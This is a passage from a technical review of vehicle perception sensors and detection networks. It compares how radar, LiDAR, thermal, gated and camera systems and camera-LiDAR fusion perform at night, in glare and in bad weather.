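The radar's error was large but changed little with light or rain. The LiDAR's error rose almost fivefold in heavy rain, though only to 7 centimetres. On a dry road, the camera's average error more than tripled at night, and its outliers rose from 140 to 217.

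These averages can mislead because errors to the left and right seem to cancel out. The camera's average error was lower in moderate rain than on a dry road, but the middle half of its errors spread over 20 centimetres instead of 15. For the radar, this spread was between 31 and 36 centimetres in all conditions. Much of its half-metre average error is therefore probably a constant offset, which could occur if the radar locates the most reflective part of a car instead of its centre. Software could partly correct such an offset.

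The night runs had good artificial lighting, and none of the tests included fog or sun glare. The LiDAR was also sparse and tracked cars reliably only up to about 30 metres, compared with about 100 metres for the camera and 200 for the radar.

Perez and colleagues found that their production camera did worse at night, while their long-range radar did not. Their tests followed Euro NCAP's 2026 conditions, which define darkness as 1 lux. They mounted the camera behind the windscreen of a saloon and the radar in its grille, and used driving robots to repeat each approach to a target car. Satellite positioning gave the true distance to within 2 centimetres. They calculated how often each sensor reported the target in each 10-metre interval up to 150 metres.

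Night had the largest effect of all the conditions tested on the track. The camera also detected cars at unusual angles less often beyond 100 metres. Unusual angles increased the radar's sideways error, and nearby clutter slightly changed its distance error. Neither sensor detected crossing cars early enough for a useful comparison. The tests involved only cars, so they don't show whether the radar would have detected pedestrians that the camera missed.

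For sun glare, Euro NCAP relies on manufacturers' data from public roads. Euro NCAP (2026) asks manufacturers to report which road users their system can detect at night, in strong sunlight and in bad weather. The reporting form includes glare from oncoming headlights only for pedestrians. Euro NCAP accepts temporary losses of performance in some circumstances if the manufacturer describes them.

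### What radar adds to cameras and LiDAR

*K-Radar* (2022) is a Korean driving dataset with about 35,000 frames from cameras, LiDAR and imaging radar, including recordings in fog, rain, sleet and snow. Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, used it to train a network that works with any combination of the three sensors, so results on the same scenes can be compared with and without radar. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, used a network called CRN to measure what LiDAR adds to a camera and radar. The table shows average precision for cars, in percent.

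| Weather | Camera and LiDAR | Radar added | Camera and radar | LiDAR added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 78.3 | 78.8 | 39.9 | 71.1 |
| Overcast | 86.5 | 87.6 | 54.6 | 70.8 |
| Sleet | 64.2 | 74.2 | 32.4 | 44.3 |
| Heavy snow | 57.1 | 65.8 | 40.4 | 49.1 |

The left pair of columns comes from Paek and Kong, and the right pair from Park and colleagues. The two teams scored detections differently, so scores are comparable only within each pair.

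Radar raised the score by 10 points in sleet and 9 in heavy snow, but by almost nothing in normal weather. For buses and lorries, it raised the score from 39.6% to 68.9% in heavy snow but lowered it slightly in sleet. Part of the benefit in snow may arise because snow covers the LiDAR. Paek and Kong show a case in which snow on the sensor blocked its forward view.

LiDAR added 31 points in normal weather and still added 27 in rain and 21 in fog, but only 9 in heavy snow. However, Park and colleagues discarded the radar's height measurements to fit CRN's input format, which probably made the version without LiDAR worse. Paek and Kong used a single front camera with images reduced to 704 by 256 pixels. Neither experiment shows how well the best possible camera-radar system would perform.

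The RAF method adds a camera to a network that already combines LiDAR and radar. It estimates which parts of the image snow or rain has degraded and gives them less weight. Average precision in bird's-eye view rose from 76.8% to 82.0% in normal weather, from 89.7% to 93.9% in fog and from 53.8% to 60.4% in heavy snow. Average precision on the stricter 3D measure fell slightly in rain and sleet. A later section covers why adding a camera can lower a score.

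These results can't be compared reliably across weather conditions. Huang and colleagues found that 40% of labelled objects in severe weather were within 25 metres, compared with 37% in normal weather, which makes the severe-weather scenes easier. They avoided this problem by adding simulated fog to the LiDAR data from Delft and leaving the radar data unchanged. At about 50 metres' visibility, mAP fell from 70% to 54% for LiDAR alone and from 80% to 65% for LiDAR with radar. At about 15 metres, the scores were 9% and 29%, so radar helped, but performance remained far below normal.

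All of these experiments compare weather conditions, not lighting. The physics and the track tests show that radar keeps working at night, but the K-Radar scores don't measure how much it improves detection in the dark.

### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the heat radiation that objects emit, usually at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, so it needs no headlamps or other light. Total heat radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so clothing at 28 °C emits about 28% more than a road at 10 °C. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), a thermal detector for children and other short pedestrians, relies on this contrast between people and their surroundings at night. Carmakers have sold thermal night vision since 2000, at first only as a display for the driver.

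Glare has much less effect on a thermal camera. Headlamps emit little radiation at these wavelengths, apart from the heat of the lamp. At 10 micrometres, the sun's disc is about 400 times as bright as a surface at room temperature, whereas in visible light it is about 46,000 times as bright as a sunlit white wall. The sun can still produce a bright spot in a thermal image, but far less light scatters over the rest of the picture.

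A thermal camera's benefit in fog depends on the size of the droplets. *A High-Performance Thermal Infrared Object Detection Framework with Centralized Regulation* (2025) says that thermal radiation can penetrate smoke, dust and fog. This is most plausible for smoke and thin haze, whose particles are much smaller than 10 micrometres. Many fog droplets are about as large as the radiation's wavelength and scatter it strongly, so a thermal camera offers much less of an advantage in dense fog than radar does.

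Thermal contrast can also disappear. On a summer evening the road may be as warm as a pedestrian's clothes, and rain evens out temperatures. Shadows can appear as cool patches that remain for a while after the object casting them has moved. Lane paint is usually close to the temperature of the asphalt, and a thermal image can't show the colour of a traffic light. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) also names low resolution and a lack of fine texture as obstacles to detection. A single thermal camera doesn't measure distance. It also has to be mounted outside, where it gets dirty, because ordinary windscreen glass blocks thermal infrared.

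### Gated and short-wave infrared cameras

A gated camera flashes near-infrared laser light and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. To record objects between 60 and 120 metres away, it keeps the shutter open from 400 to 800 nanoseconds after the flash. Light that nearby fog scatters back arrives earlier, while the shutter is closed. In a fog-chamber picture from *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), fog and a car's headlamps hide much of the scene from an ordinary camera but have almost no effect on the gated image.

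The short opening also lets in less light from other sources. If the camera adds up 1,000 flashes, its shutter is open for a total of 0.4 milliseconds, a fiftieth of a 20-millisecond exposure. Some sunlight still enters, and a low sun directly in view can saturate pixels. The camera in *Gated2Gated* (2021) therefore takes one picture without the laser along with three gated ones, and records a full set 30 times a second.

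These pictures also contain information about distance. After subtracting the background light, each pixel's value is:

Z = α × C(r) × β

Here α is the object's reflectivity, β is the share of light that gets through the air, and C(r) describes how strongly that gate records light from distance r. Dividing the values from two overlapping gates cancels α and β, leaving a ratio that depends only on distance. *Gated2Depth* (2019) uses a network to turn a few gated images into a distance for every pixel, and reports accuracy comparable to that of a scanning LiDAR. Noise makes the ratio unreliable for dark or distant objects, and objects can move between exposures.

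Gating removes the light that fog scatters back, but fog still weakens the flash with distance, just as it weakens a LiDAR pulse. The flash also has to light the whole view at once, and *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) names the eye-safety limit on laser power as the main constraint. Because the laser has only one colour, a gated image can't show whether something is red or green.

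Gated cameras have nevertheless improved detection when combined with other sensors. In *HRFuser* (2022), combining an ordinary camera, gated camera, radar and LiDAR worked best in all conditions except dense fog, where leaving out the LiDAR gave the best result. The network was not trained on foggy LiDAR data, which partly explains that result. *SAMFusion* (2025) reports that using camera data as well as point clouds to identify possible objects improved night-time pedestrian detection by 15.2%, and that leaving out the gated camera slightly reduced performance at night.

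Short-wave infrared cameras record reflected light at wavelengths of roughly 1 to 1.7 micrometres. *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions* (2026) reports that glare on the windscreen near a tunnel exit sharply reduced vehicle detection with an ordinary camera, but detection with the infrared camera stayed relatively stable. These cameras need a light source, however, and LED headlamps emit almost nothing at these wavelengths. Unlike a thermal camera, a short-wave infrared camera would therefore need an infrared lamp on an unlit road.

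## How detection networks perform by day, at night and in strong sun

On real recordings, camera-based detection networks lose accuracy at night. Even in daylight, they trail LiDAR networks by a wide margin, mainly because they have to estimate distances that LiDAR measures.

### How a camera network places objects in 3D

A camera network first turns each image into features, which are lists of numbers that each describe a small patch. If each patch is 16 pixels square, an image of 1,600 by 900 pixels yields about 5,600 lists. Training makes the numbers vary with useful patterns such as wheels, legs and lane paint, though no single number has a fixed meaning.

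The network then estimates how far away the contents of each patch are. A single image doesn't determine this, so the network usually assigns probabilities to many distances, such as 60% to 50 metres and 40% to 55. Next, it copies the patch's features into a top-down grid of the road, often called a bird's-eye view. The features go into the cells along the camera's line of sight through the patch, weighted by the probability of each cell's distance. A final stage searches the grid for patterns typical of a car or a pedestrian and predicts the class, size and heading of each object.

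An object's sideways position depends on its estimated distance:

x = d × u / f

Here d is the distance ahead, u is the number of pixels between the object and the centre of the image, and f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose a pedestrian 50 metres ahead appears 400 pixels to the right of centre, and the focal length is 2,000 pixels. The pedestrian is then 10 metres to the right. If the network estimates 55 metres instead of 50, it places the pedestrian 11 metres to the right. The box is then 5.1 metres too far away along the line of sight, although the network found the right pixels and class. The maximum error allowed in nuScenes is 4 metres, so the pedestrian counts as missed and the box as a false alarm.

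Darkness makes errors in estimating distance more likely because it hides cues such as the point where a person's feet meet the road. The network then spreads its probabilities over more distances, which smears its features along the line of sight.

*RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tested some camera networks that estimate distance as a separate step and some that don't. DETR3D, which doesn't, starts from candidate positions in 3D, projects each one into the images and collects the features there. But candidates at 50 and 55 metres on the same line of sight land on the same pixels, so the network still has to infer the distance from the picture.

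### How a LiDAR network places objects in 3D

A LiDAR network starts from points that already have 3D positions. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes several designs. VoxelNet groups the points into small boxes, PointPillars groups them into upright columns to save computing time, and PointRCNN works on individual points.

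In *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) used a version of CenterPoint, a common LiDAR network, that divides space into cells 10 centimetres long and wide and 20 centimetres high. Its grid covers 100 by 100 metres and has a million columns, most of them empty. An early stage summarises the points in each occupied cell as a list of features. Further layers combine neighbouring cells and merge the heights into a top-down grid. The last stage finds the centres of objects and predicts their boxes, much as in a camera network.

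In a LiDAR network, the features are in the right place from the start. A timing error of one nanosecond moves a point by only one or two cells. The network is more likely to get a distant object's class wrong than its position, because three points on a pedestrian look much like three points on a post.

In daytime tests by Xie, Rößle and colleagues, CenterPoint's correct boxes were on average 21 centimetres from the true position, while those of the camera network PETR were 87 centimetres away. The real difference is probably larger, because under the nuScenes rules this average excludes boxes that are more than 2 metres off.

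### Labelling pixels by day and at night

*TriLICT* offers a recent comparison on real night-time data. Its networks perform segmentation, labelling each pixel as car, pedestrian or background, but don't estimate positions in 3D. The team mounted a camera and a 128-beam LiDAR on a wheeled ground robot, recorded 2,958 frames by day and 4,486 at night, and trained separate networks for day and night. The table shows the IoU between the predicted and labelled pixels, in percent.

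| Network | Cars, day | Cars, night | Pedestrians, day | Pedestrians, night | Mean, day | Mean, night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SegFormer-B2 (camera) | 94.9 | 63.4 | 68.3 | 49.0 | 81.6 | 56.2 |
| TriLICT without LiDAR (camera) | 94.3 | 63.5 | 66.9 | 41.6 | 80.6 | 52.6 |
| DeepLabV3+ (camera) | 94.7 | 60.5 | 65.3 | 34.1 | 80.0 | 47.3 |
| CLFT (camera and LiDAR) | 93.2 | 71.7 | 64.8 | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
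| TriLICT (camera and LiDAR) | 94.2 | 73.7 | 66.7 | 74.3 | 80.4 | 74.0 |

By day, adding LiDAR made no difference. At night, TriLICT's mean score was 18 points higher than the best camera network's, and its pedestrian score was 25 points higher. The LiDAR also recorded ambient near-infrared light, but at night this channel read zero for more than half of the valid pixels. Networks scored about the same with and without it, so the benefit came from the laser's own light.

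TriLICT scored higher on pedestrians at night than by day because the pedestrians were much closer to the robot at night. The median pedestrian covered 3,528 pixels at night and 93 by day, and small outlines are harder to match. If a predicted outline is one pixel too small on every side, its IoU is 0.58 for a pedestrian 6 pixels wide and 16 high, but 0.93 for one 37 wide and 95 high. SegFormer-B2 scored 19 points lower on pedestrians at night even though they were much larger, so its scores probably understate the effect of darkness.

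TriLICT also lost 20 points on cars at night. The cause is unclear because the team didn't test a network that uses only LiDAR. The LiDAR covered only 75% of the camera's view at night, compared with 87.5% by day, and its outlines may be coarser than those from a well-lit image.

The labels may have favoured LiDAR. The night images were too dark for people to label reliably, so the team drew the labels mainly on LiDAR data and transferred them to the camera view. If the transfer shifts a label sideways by 3 pixels, even a perfect outline of a pedestrian 37 pixels wide gets an IoU of only 0.85. The LiDAR input went through a similar transfer and may have shifted in the same way. However, labels drawn on the camera images would have favoured the camera. Nobody would have labelled a pedestrian who was invisible in the picture, so a camera network would not have been penalised for missing that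 person.

The night recordings come from a single session, and a road car's headlamps would probably light nearby pedestrians better. The result is good evidence that LiDAR helps when the camera image is almost black, but the 18-point advantage may not apply to ordinary night driving.

### Detecting vehicles in roadworks

Xie, Rößle and colleagues tested 3D detection at much higher speeds. They drove through the same 6 to 7 kilometres of roadworks on a German motorway by day and at night, about a week apart, with six cameras and a 128-beam LiDAR. They too trained separate networks on the day and night recordings. The table shows average precision in percent, first by day and then at night.

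| Network | Cars | Trucks | Trailers | Barriers | All classes tested (mAP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CenterPoint (LiDAR) | 95 → 88 | 89 → 87 | 87 → 44 | 86 → 92 | 76 → 78 |
| PETR (camera) | 60 → 43 | 47 → 57 | 39 → 1 | 39 → 30 | 37 → 33 |
| BEVFusion (camera and LiDAR) | 95 → 93 | 85 → 85 | 83 → 42 | 80 → 90 | 75 → 78 |

PETR, which uses cameras, trailed the LiDAR-based CenterPoint by 39 points by day and 45 at night. For cars, the gap grew from 35 points to 45. Darkness widened the gap, but most of it was already present by day. CenterPoint also led by 97% to 56% in the team's simulated roadworks, even though simulated images avoid some of the problems of real cameras.

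The nuScenes detection score combines mAP with errors in position, size and heading. CenterPoint scored 79.4 by day and 81.6 at night, BEVFusion 76.6 and 77.7, and PETR 43.5 and 44.0. PETR's mAP was lower at night, but its detection score rose because its correct boxes had smaller errors in size and heading.

The team warns against comparing the day and night totals directly. The night test leaves out buses, motorcycles and pedestrians because the night recordings contain too few of them. On the four classes included in both tests, CenterPoint's average precision fell from 89% by day to 78% at night, and PETR's fell from 46% to 33%. The gap between them was therefore almost the same, at 43 points by day and 45 at night.

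Most of CenterPoint's loss came from trailers. Darkness doesn't weaken a laser echo, so a lack of examples is the more likely cause. The night recordings contain 1,924 labelled trailer boxes, from only 48 trailers, compared with 26,434 boxes by day. A camera network trained on so few night examples would also do badly, even if its images contained enough information.

The team tested this by adding training data. DrivIng, a general driving dataset with a similar set of sensors, raised PETR's mAP at night from 33% to 40%. Adding simulated roadworks raised it to 44%, slightly above the 41% that PETR reached by day with the same additions. The cameras and the darkness were unchanged, so a shortage of training data had caused part of the weakness. But the same additions also raised CenterPoint's mAP at night, from 78% to 86%, so PETR remained 42 points behind.

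These results cannot show how well the networks detect pedestrians at night, because the night recordings contain only 39 labelled pedestrian boxes, showing two people. All the test sequences come from the same stretch of road as the training sequences, so every network probably scored higher than it would on a new road.

The team also tested two networks that plan the car's path from camera and LiDAR data. At night, their average error against the path the car took over the next two seconds rose from 0.74 to 0.90 metres for one network and from 0.62 to 0.94 metres for the other. The team attributes this to poorer perception in low light. However, the car also drove faster at night, about 77 km/h instead of 67, so the same percentage error in predicted speed would produce a larger error in metres.

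### Why day and night scores are hard to compare

Night recordings usually contain fewer and different road users, which can lower a network's score even if its sensor works perfectly. Dong and colleagues tested ten detectors on nuScenes, mostly with simulated damage, but also scored them on the dataset's real day and night recordings. The table shows mAP, in percent, for three of the detectors.

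| Network | Day | Night | Loss in points | Relative loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEVFormer (camera) | 41.9 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 49% |
| CenterPoint (LiDAR) | 56.7 | 31.0 | 25.7 | 45% |
| BEVFusion (camera and LiDAR) | 67.5 | 39.5 | 28.0 | 42% |

CenterPoint uses no camera images, yet it lost almost half its score at night. The mix of objects in the night scenes probably explains much of this drop. The nuScenes score is an average over ten object classes, and its software gives a class with no examples a zero. If three classes are missing from the night scenes, even a perfect detector scores only 70%.

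CenterPoint, the LiDAR network, lost more points than the camera network, but the camera network lost a larger share of its score. Because the networks start from different levels, relative loss is the better measure of how sensitive each one is to light. Their scores at night are more useful for deciding which one to use, and CenterPoint was still 10 points ahead.

CenterPoint's drop in score at night gives a rough idea of how much harder the night scenes are for reasons other than light. It kept 55% of its daytime score, while BEVFormer kept 51%. If everything except light affected both networks equally, darkness reduced BEVFormer's score by only about 7%. The same calculation for the four shared classes in *WorkIng* gives 19% for PETR, or 10% without trailers. The assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, but these results suggest that comparing raw day and night scores greatly exaggerates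 the effect of darkness on these camera networks.

Labels can favour LiDAR in 3D detection too. Annotators usually draw the boxes around LiDAR points, and the nuScenes rules remove objects that no LiDAR or radar point hits. If the LiDAR and radar both miss a dark object that the camera detects, the LiDAR network is not penalised for missing it, and the camera network's correct box counts as a false alarm.

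### Simulated sunlight

Real recordings rarely show the same scene with and without glare, so researchers have often simulated glare by altering existing data. In 2023, Dong and colleagues built two widely used corruption benchmarks, KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, from the KITTI and nuScenes datasets. The full set of 27 simulated corruptions, each at five strengths, includes strong sunlight.

The software draws a sun 30 to 70 pixels in size on the camera image and adds random noise to LiDAR points in the direction of the sun. Depending on the strength, the noise moves 1% to 5% of the points, typically by about 2 metres.

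The sunlight simulation by Dong and colleagues doesn't match the physics. Sunlight can hide weak echoes, and a sun in view can produce false points, but neither effect moves the points on a nearby car by 2 metres. They cite the *LIBRE* tests as the basis for their simulation, but in those tests the strong lamp made targets disappear.

The simulated glare in the camera image is too mild. A sun of this size covers at most about 1% of a nuScenes image, whereas real glare can lower the contrast across the whole picture. Drawing a sun on a finished image also can't reproduce the effect of automatic exposure.

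On nuScenes-C, simulated sunlight lowered the mAP of the LiDAR detector CenterPoint from 59.3% to 54.2% but left that of the camera detector BEVFormer unchanged at 41.7%. Taken at face value, these results would mean that sunlight harms LiDAR and not cameras, the opposite of what the physics and sensor measurements show.

LiDAR networks also responded very differently to the same noise. On KITTI-C, SECOND's average precision for cars fell from 81.6% to 78.3%, while 3DSSD, a network designed for speed, fell from 80.0% to 26.1%. The test therefore measures how a network handles misplaced points more than how it handles sunlight.

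Despite the sunlight result, Dong and colleagues conclude that their benchmark shows "the indispensability of LiDAR point clouds", or else a need for more robust camera networks. They base this on the average loss over all kinds of damage, which on nuScenes-C was more than 40% of the score for camera networks and less than 20% for LiDAR and combined networks. But the averages cover different kinds of damage for each sensor, and the team warns that they are not directly comparable. Snow and image noise caused much of the camera networks' loss. The noise is the closest thing in the benchmark to darkness, and the most common type cut BEVFormer's mAP from 41.7% to 15.0%. The noise isn't matched to any measured light level, so this result can't show how the network would perform on a particular road at night.

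Researchers still use these tests. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) covers three weather conditions, including strong sunlight from KITTI-C. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) applies a similar approach to networks that combine cameras and LiDAR.

Newer networks score higher in simulated sun. *RoboFusion* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) both adapt a large image model called SAM for 3D detection. The network in the second paper is called RoboDistill. The table shows mAP on nuScenes-C, in percent.

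| Network | Sensors | Original data | Simulated sun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEVFormer | Camera | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| RoboDistill | Camera | 53.3 | 52.2 |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 59.3 | 54.2 |
| RoboDistill | LiDAR | 65.1 | 65.0 |
| BEVFusion | Camera and LiDAR | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| CMT | Camera and LiDAR | 70.3 | 63.6 |
| RoboFusion | Camera and LiDAR | 69.9 | 67.2 |
| RoboDistill | Camera and LiDAR | 70.5 | 68.6 |

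Both teams first trained their image model to restore images damaged in the same ways as the benchmark's, including by simulated sunlight. When Song, Liu and colleagues used the original SAM instead, the combined network scored 57.9% in simulated sun, so this training added almost 11 points. It is unclear how much of this improvement would carry over to real glare, which looks different.

### Simulated darkness and brightness

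Xie, Kong and colleagues tested 26 camera networks on nuScenes images with eight kinds of damage, including added brightness and darkness, each at three strengths. Added brightness reduced performance the least, even though it changed the pixel values much more than motion blur did. A plausible reason is that adding the same amount to every pixel preserves the differences between pixels until the brightest ones saturate. But this uniform change also makes the test images more like slightly overexposed pictures than pictures taken into a low sun.

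Darkness was harder. Networks that made larger errors in estimating distance in the dark also tended to lose more of their detection score, as one would expect if misplaced objects count as missed. To compare networks, the team used a corruption error:

corruption error = 100 × sum of (1 − NDS) / sum of (1 − NDS of DETR3D)

NDS is the nuScenes detection score, which ranges from 0 to 1, and both sums run over the three strengths. A value above 100 means that the network did worse than DETR3D. In the dark, BEVFormer, which like DETR3D has no separate distance step, had values of 104 to 105. Four versions of BEVDet, which has that step, had values between 119 and 132.

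The team concludes that networks without a separate distance step can be more robust, especially if they were first trained on a related task. However, image size could explain part of the difference. The BEVDet versions used images of 704 by 256 pixels, while DETR3D used 1,600 by 900, so a distant pedestrian covered far fewer pixels in BEVDet's images.

SOLOFusion, which estimates distance explicitly and also uses earlier frames, allows a cleaner comparison. Its corruption error in the dark fell from 110 with a short history of frames to 100 with a long history at the same image size, level with DETR3D. Earlier frames show an object from other positions as the car moves, which gives another cue to distance.

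The benchmark also shows that relative loss can be misleading. On average across all eight kinds of damage, DETR3D kept 71% of its original score and Sparse4D only 55%. But both ended up at about 0.30, because Sparse4D had started at 0.54 and DETR3D at 0.42.

The team chose levels of darkening that avoid very large drops in performance, so the test doesn't represent nearly black scenes like those in *TriLICT*. Darkening a daytime picture also leaves out the headlamps, street lamps and glare of a real night. The results are more useful for comparing network designs than for predicting how many pedestrians a car would miss on an unlit road.

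## Why adding a camera to LiDAR can help or hurt in bad light

Several networks that combine camera images with LiDAR points do worse at night than their own LiDAR-only versions, although they could in principle match those versions by ignoring the images when they are useless. Whether this happens depends on where the network combines the two kinds of data, how it weights them, and which images it trained on.

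### Where camera and LiDAR data meet

Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes stands 40 metres ahead on an unlit road, and ten LiDAR points land on them. In the camera image, the pedestrian is almost black. A moment later, an oncoming headlamp turns that part of the image white.

The simplest design attaches image labels to LiDAR points. An image network gives each pixel a score for each class, such as 90% pedestrian and 10% background. Software then finds the pixel each LiDAR point falls on and attaches that pixel's scores to the point's position and intensity. A LiDAR network detects objects from the labelled points. *MultiCorrupt* names PointPainting as an early example.

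When the image is dark, the image network may classify the pedestrian's pixels as background, so all ten points get the wrong label. Their positions are still correct, but points labelled as background rarely belonged to pedestrians in training, so the LiDAR network may discard a shape it would have recognised without the labels. Where the image is saturated to white, every point can get the same arbitrary label.

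This design also wastes most of the image. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that with a 32-beam LiDAR, fewer than 5% of the camera features match a LiDAR point. Its network instead merges the camera and LiDAR features on a top-down grid, using estimated distances to place the camera features, as the camera networks in the previous section do. In a typical set-up, six cameras each produce 32 by 88 features, and the network spreads each feature over 118 possible distances, which gives about 2 million positions per frame. The network then joins each grid cell's list of camera numbers end to end with its list of LiDAR numbers, and further layers combine neighbouring cells.

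As in a camera-only network, darkness smears the camera features along the line of sight. The LiDAR features in the pedestrian's cell don't change, but the next layer adds the two sets of features together using weights fixed in training. If the training images were mostly bright, the unfamiliar camera features can lower the total below the detection threshold. In a white image, they can also cause a false detection in an empty cell.

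A third design uses object queries, lists of numbers that each represent one possible object. In *TransFusion* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the network first predicts a box for each query from the LiDAR data. It then projects the box into the image and compares the query with the image features around that spot. This comparison, called attention, gives each feature a weight that depends on the current image, and the network uses the weighted features to refine the box. If that part of the image is black from darkness or white from glare, the query still receives some useless features, because the weights always add up to one. But these features only adjust a box that the network has already predicted from the LiDAR data.

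The last option is to run separate camera and LiDAR detectors and merge their detections at the end. In the dark, the camera detector may not find the pedestrian. A rule that keeps objects found by either sensor preserves the LiDAR detection, while a rule that requires both sensors to find the object deletes it. In glare, the either-sensor rule also keeps any false object that the camera detector finds in the white patch. Late merging also loses weak evidence. If each detector gives the pedestrian a confidence of 0.3 and discards everything below 0.5, the merging software receives neither detection.

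### Two distance estimates

A calculation with two distance estimates shows when a second sensor helps. If the errors of the two sensors are independent and average out to zero, the best way to combine them is to weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance, the square of its typical error σ:

d = (d_L / σ_L² + d_C / σ_C²) / (1 / σ_L² + 1 / σ_C²)

Here d_L is the LiDAR's estimate and d_C is the camera's. Suppose a pedestrian is 50 metres away. Only a few LiDAR points land on the person, so the LiDAR network's estimate of the person's centre is typically off by 1 metre, while the camera network's is typically off by 2 metres in daylight. The weights are 1 for the LiDAR and 1/4 for the camera, or 80% and 20% of the total. If the LiDAR estimate is 50.5 metres and the camera estimate is 49 metres, the combined estimate is 50.2 metres.

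At night, the camera's typical error might rise to 10 metres. If the software accounts for this, it reduces the camera's weight to 1%. If it still uses an error of 2 metres, the weight stays at 20%, and a camera estimate of 62 metres moves the combined estimate to 52.8 metres.

| Situation | Camera's real error | Error the software assumes | Camera's weight | Typical error of the combined estimate |
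| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiDAR alone | – | – | 0% | 1.00 m |
| Day | 2 m | 2 m | 20% | 0.89 m |
| Night, correct assumption | 10 m | 10 m | 1% | 0.995 m |
| Night, wrong assumption | 10 m | 2 m | 20% | 2.15 m |

With the wrong assumption, the combined estimate is more than twice as bad as LiDAR alone, yet the software still calculates a typical error of 0.89 metres. Even a partly blinded camera can make the estimate worse. The combined estimate is worse than LiDAR alone whenever the camera's real error exceeds √(σ_L² + 2s²), where s is the camera error that the software assumes. In this example, the limit is 3 metres.

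The damage is much smaller if the LiDAR is accurate. With a typical LiDAR error of 10 centimetres, the same blinded camera gets a weight of 0.25%, and the combined error is 10.3 centimetres. A blinded camera is therefore unlikely to ruin the measured distance to a nearby car. It can do more harm where the LiDAR evidence is weak, for example when the system has to decide whether a few distant points are a person or a post.

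Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has cited conflict between sensors as a reason not to add LiDAR or radar to cameras. Any sensor, including a camera, can make the combined result worse if the software underestimates that sensor's error.

### Fusion networks that did worse than LiDAR at night

Most fusion networks don't calculate variances, but the weights they learn have a similar role. In *UP-Fuse*, Mohan, Drews and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when networks learn those weights only from daytime data. They trained four methods on 630 daytime scenes from nuScenes and tested them on 15 night scenes. For each method, they also trained a version that used only LiDAR.

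The task was panoptic segmentation, which gives every LiDAR point a class and also separates individual objects, so that two pedestrians side by side count as two. The score is panoptic quality (PQ):

PQ = sum of the IoUs of the matched segments / (TP + FP / 2 + FN / 2)

A predicted segment matches a real one if their IoU is above 0.5. TP is the number of matches, FP the number of false segments and FN the number of missed ones. Suppose a scene has four pedestrians. A network finds three of them, with IoUs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, misses the fourth and reports one that isn't there. The PQ is 2.4 / (3 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 60%. The final score is the average PQ over all classes.

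| Method | LiDAR only, night | Camera and LiDAR, night | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 63.1 | 60.0 | −3.1 |
| LCPS | 63.3 | 60.6 | −2.7 |
| IAL | 65.6 | 63.5 | −2.1 |
| UP-Fuse | 64.2 | 64.3 | +0.1 |

Adding the camera lowered the scores of the three earlier methods. Most of the loss came from countable objects such as cars and pedestrians. Panoptic-FusionNet lost 5.1 points on these objects and 1.1 on surfaces such as roads and buildings.

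UP-Fuse avoided the loss by estimating how unreliable each part of the image is. During training, the software makes a damaged copy of an image, for example by changing its brightness, adding noise or blacking it out. It then measures the distance, d, between the features of the clean and damaged versions. A small network learns to predict d from the damaged features alone, since no clean copy is available on the road. UP-Fuse multiplies the camera features by exp(−d) before adding them to the LiDAR features. About 90% of the camera's contribution remains when d is 0.1, and about 5% when d is 3.

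The predicted and real values of d had a correlation of 0.96 when the image was missing and 0.69 when its brightness had changed. The method therefore recognises a dead camera more reliably than a badly exposed image. It also measures how much damage changes the features, which is not quite the same as measuring whether they are wrong.

UP-Fuse removed the loss at night, but its camera added almost nothing overall. The camera raised the score on countable objects by 1 point and lowered it on surfaces by 0.7. With the full training data and standard test scenes, it added 5.8 points. The best score in the night test, 65.6, came from the version of IAL that used no camera.

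The size of the effect is uncertain. Fifteen nuScenes scenes contain only about five minutes of driving and lack four classes, including buses and traffic cones. UP-Fuse was also trained partly for the dark, since its damaged training images included pictures recoloured to match photographs from Dark Zurich, a collection of night-time street scenes. Mohan and colleagues don't describe the same training for the other methods in the night test, so some of UP-Fuse's advantage may come from its training images rather than its weighting.

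### Why fusion helps at night in other studies

Bai and colleagues also split nuScenes into day and night and found that the camera helped at night. They added three kinds of fusion to the same LiDAR network. The table shows mAP in percent.

| Network | Day | Night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiDAR only | 60.3 | 49.2 |
| Image features joined to points | 63.4 | 49.4 |
| PointAugmenting's fusion method | 64.3 | 51.0 |
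| TransFusion | 65.7 | 55.2 |

The main difference is probably the training data. Bai and colleagues used the standard nuScenes training set, which includes night drives, so their networks could learn what dark images look like and how much to rely on them. Mohan and colleagues deliberately left these drives out. Both results can be correct, because a camera can add information at night if the network has learned to use night images, and can hurt performance if it has not.

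The fusion method matters too. Joining image features directly to LiDAR points raised the score by 3.1 points in daylight but only 0.2 at night, while TransFusion raised it by 5.4 in daylight and 6.0 at night. The nuScenes night drives were on city streets, where lamps and headlights leave useful detail in many images.

Some studies appear to disagree only because they use different baselines. *TriLICT* measured its large gain at night against a camera-only network, so the result shows that LiDAR helps a camera in the dark, but not that a camera helps LiDAR. In the *WorkIng* roadworks tests, the combined network and the LiDAR network scored the same at night.

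### Training with a sensor missing

A common way to make a network less dependent on one sensor is to remove that sensor's data from randomly chosen training examples. To remove the camera data, the software replaces the image or its features with zeros. The network then has to find objects from LiDAR points alone, so it can't learn to require a matching image.

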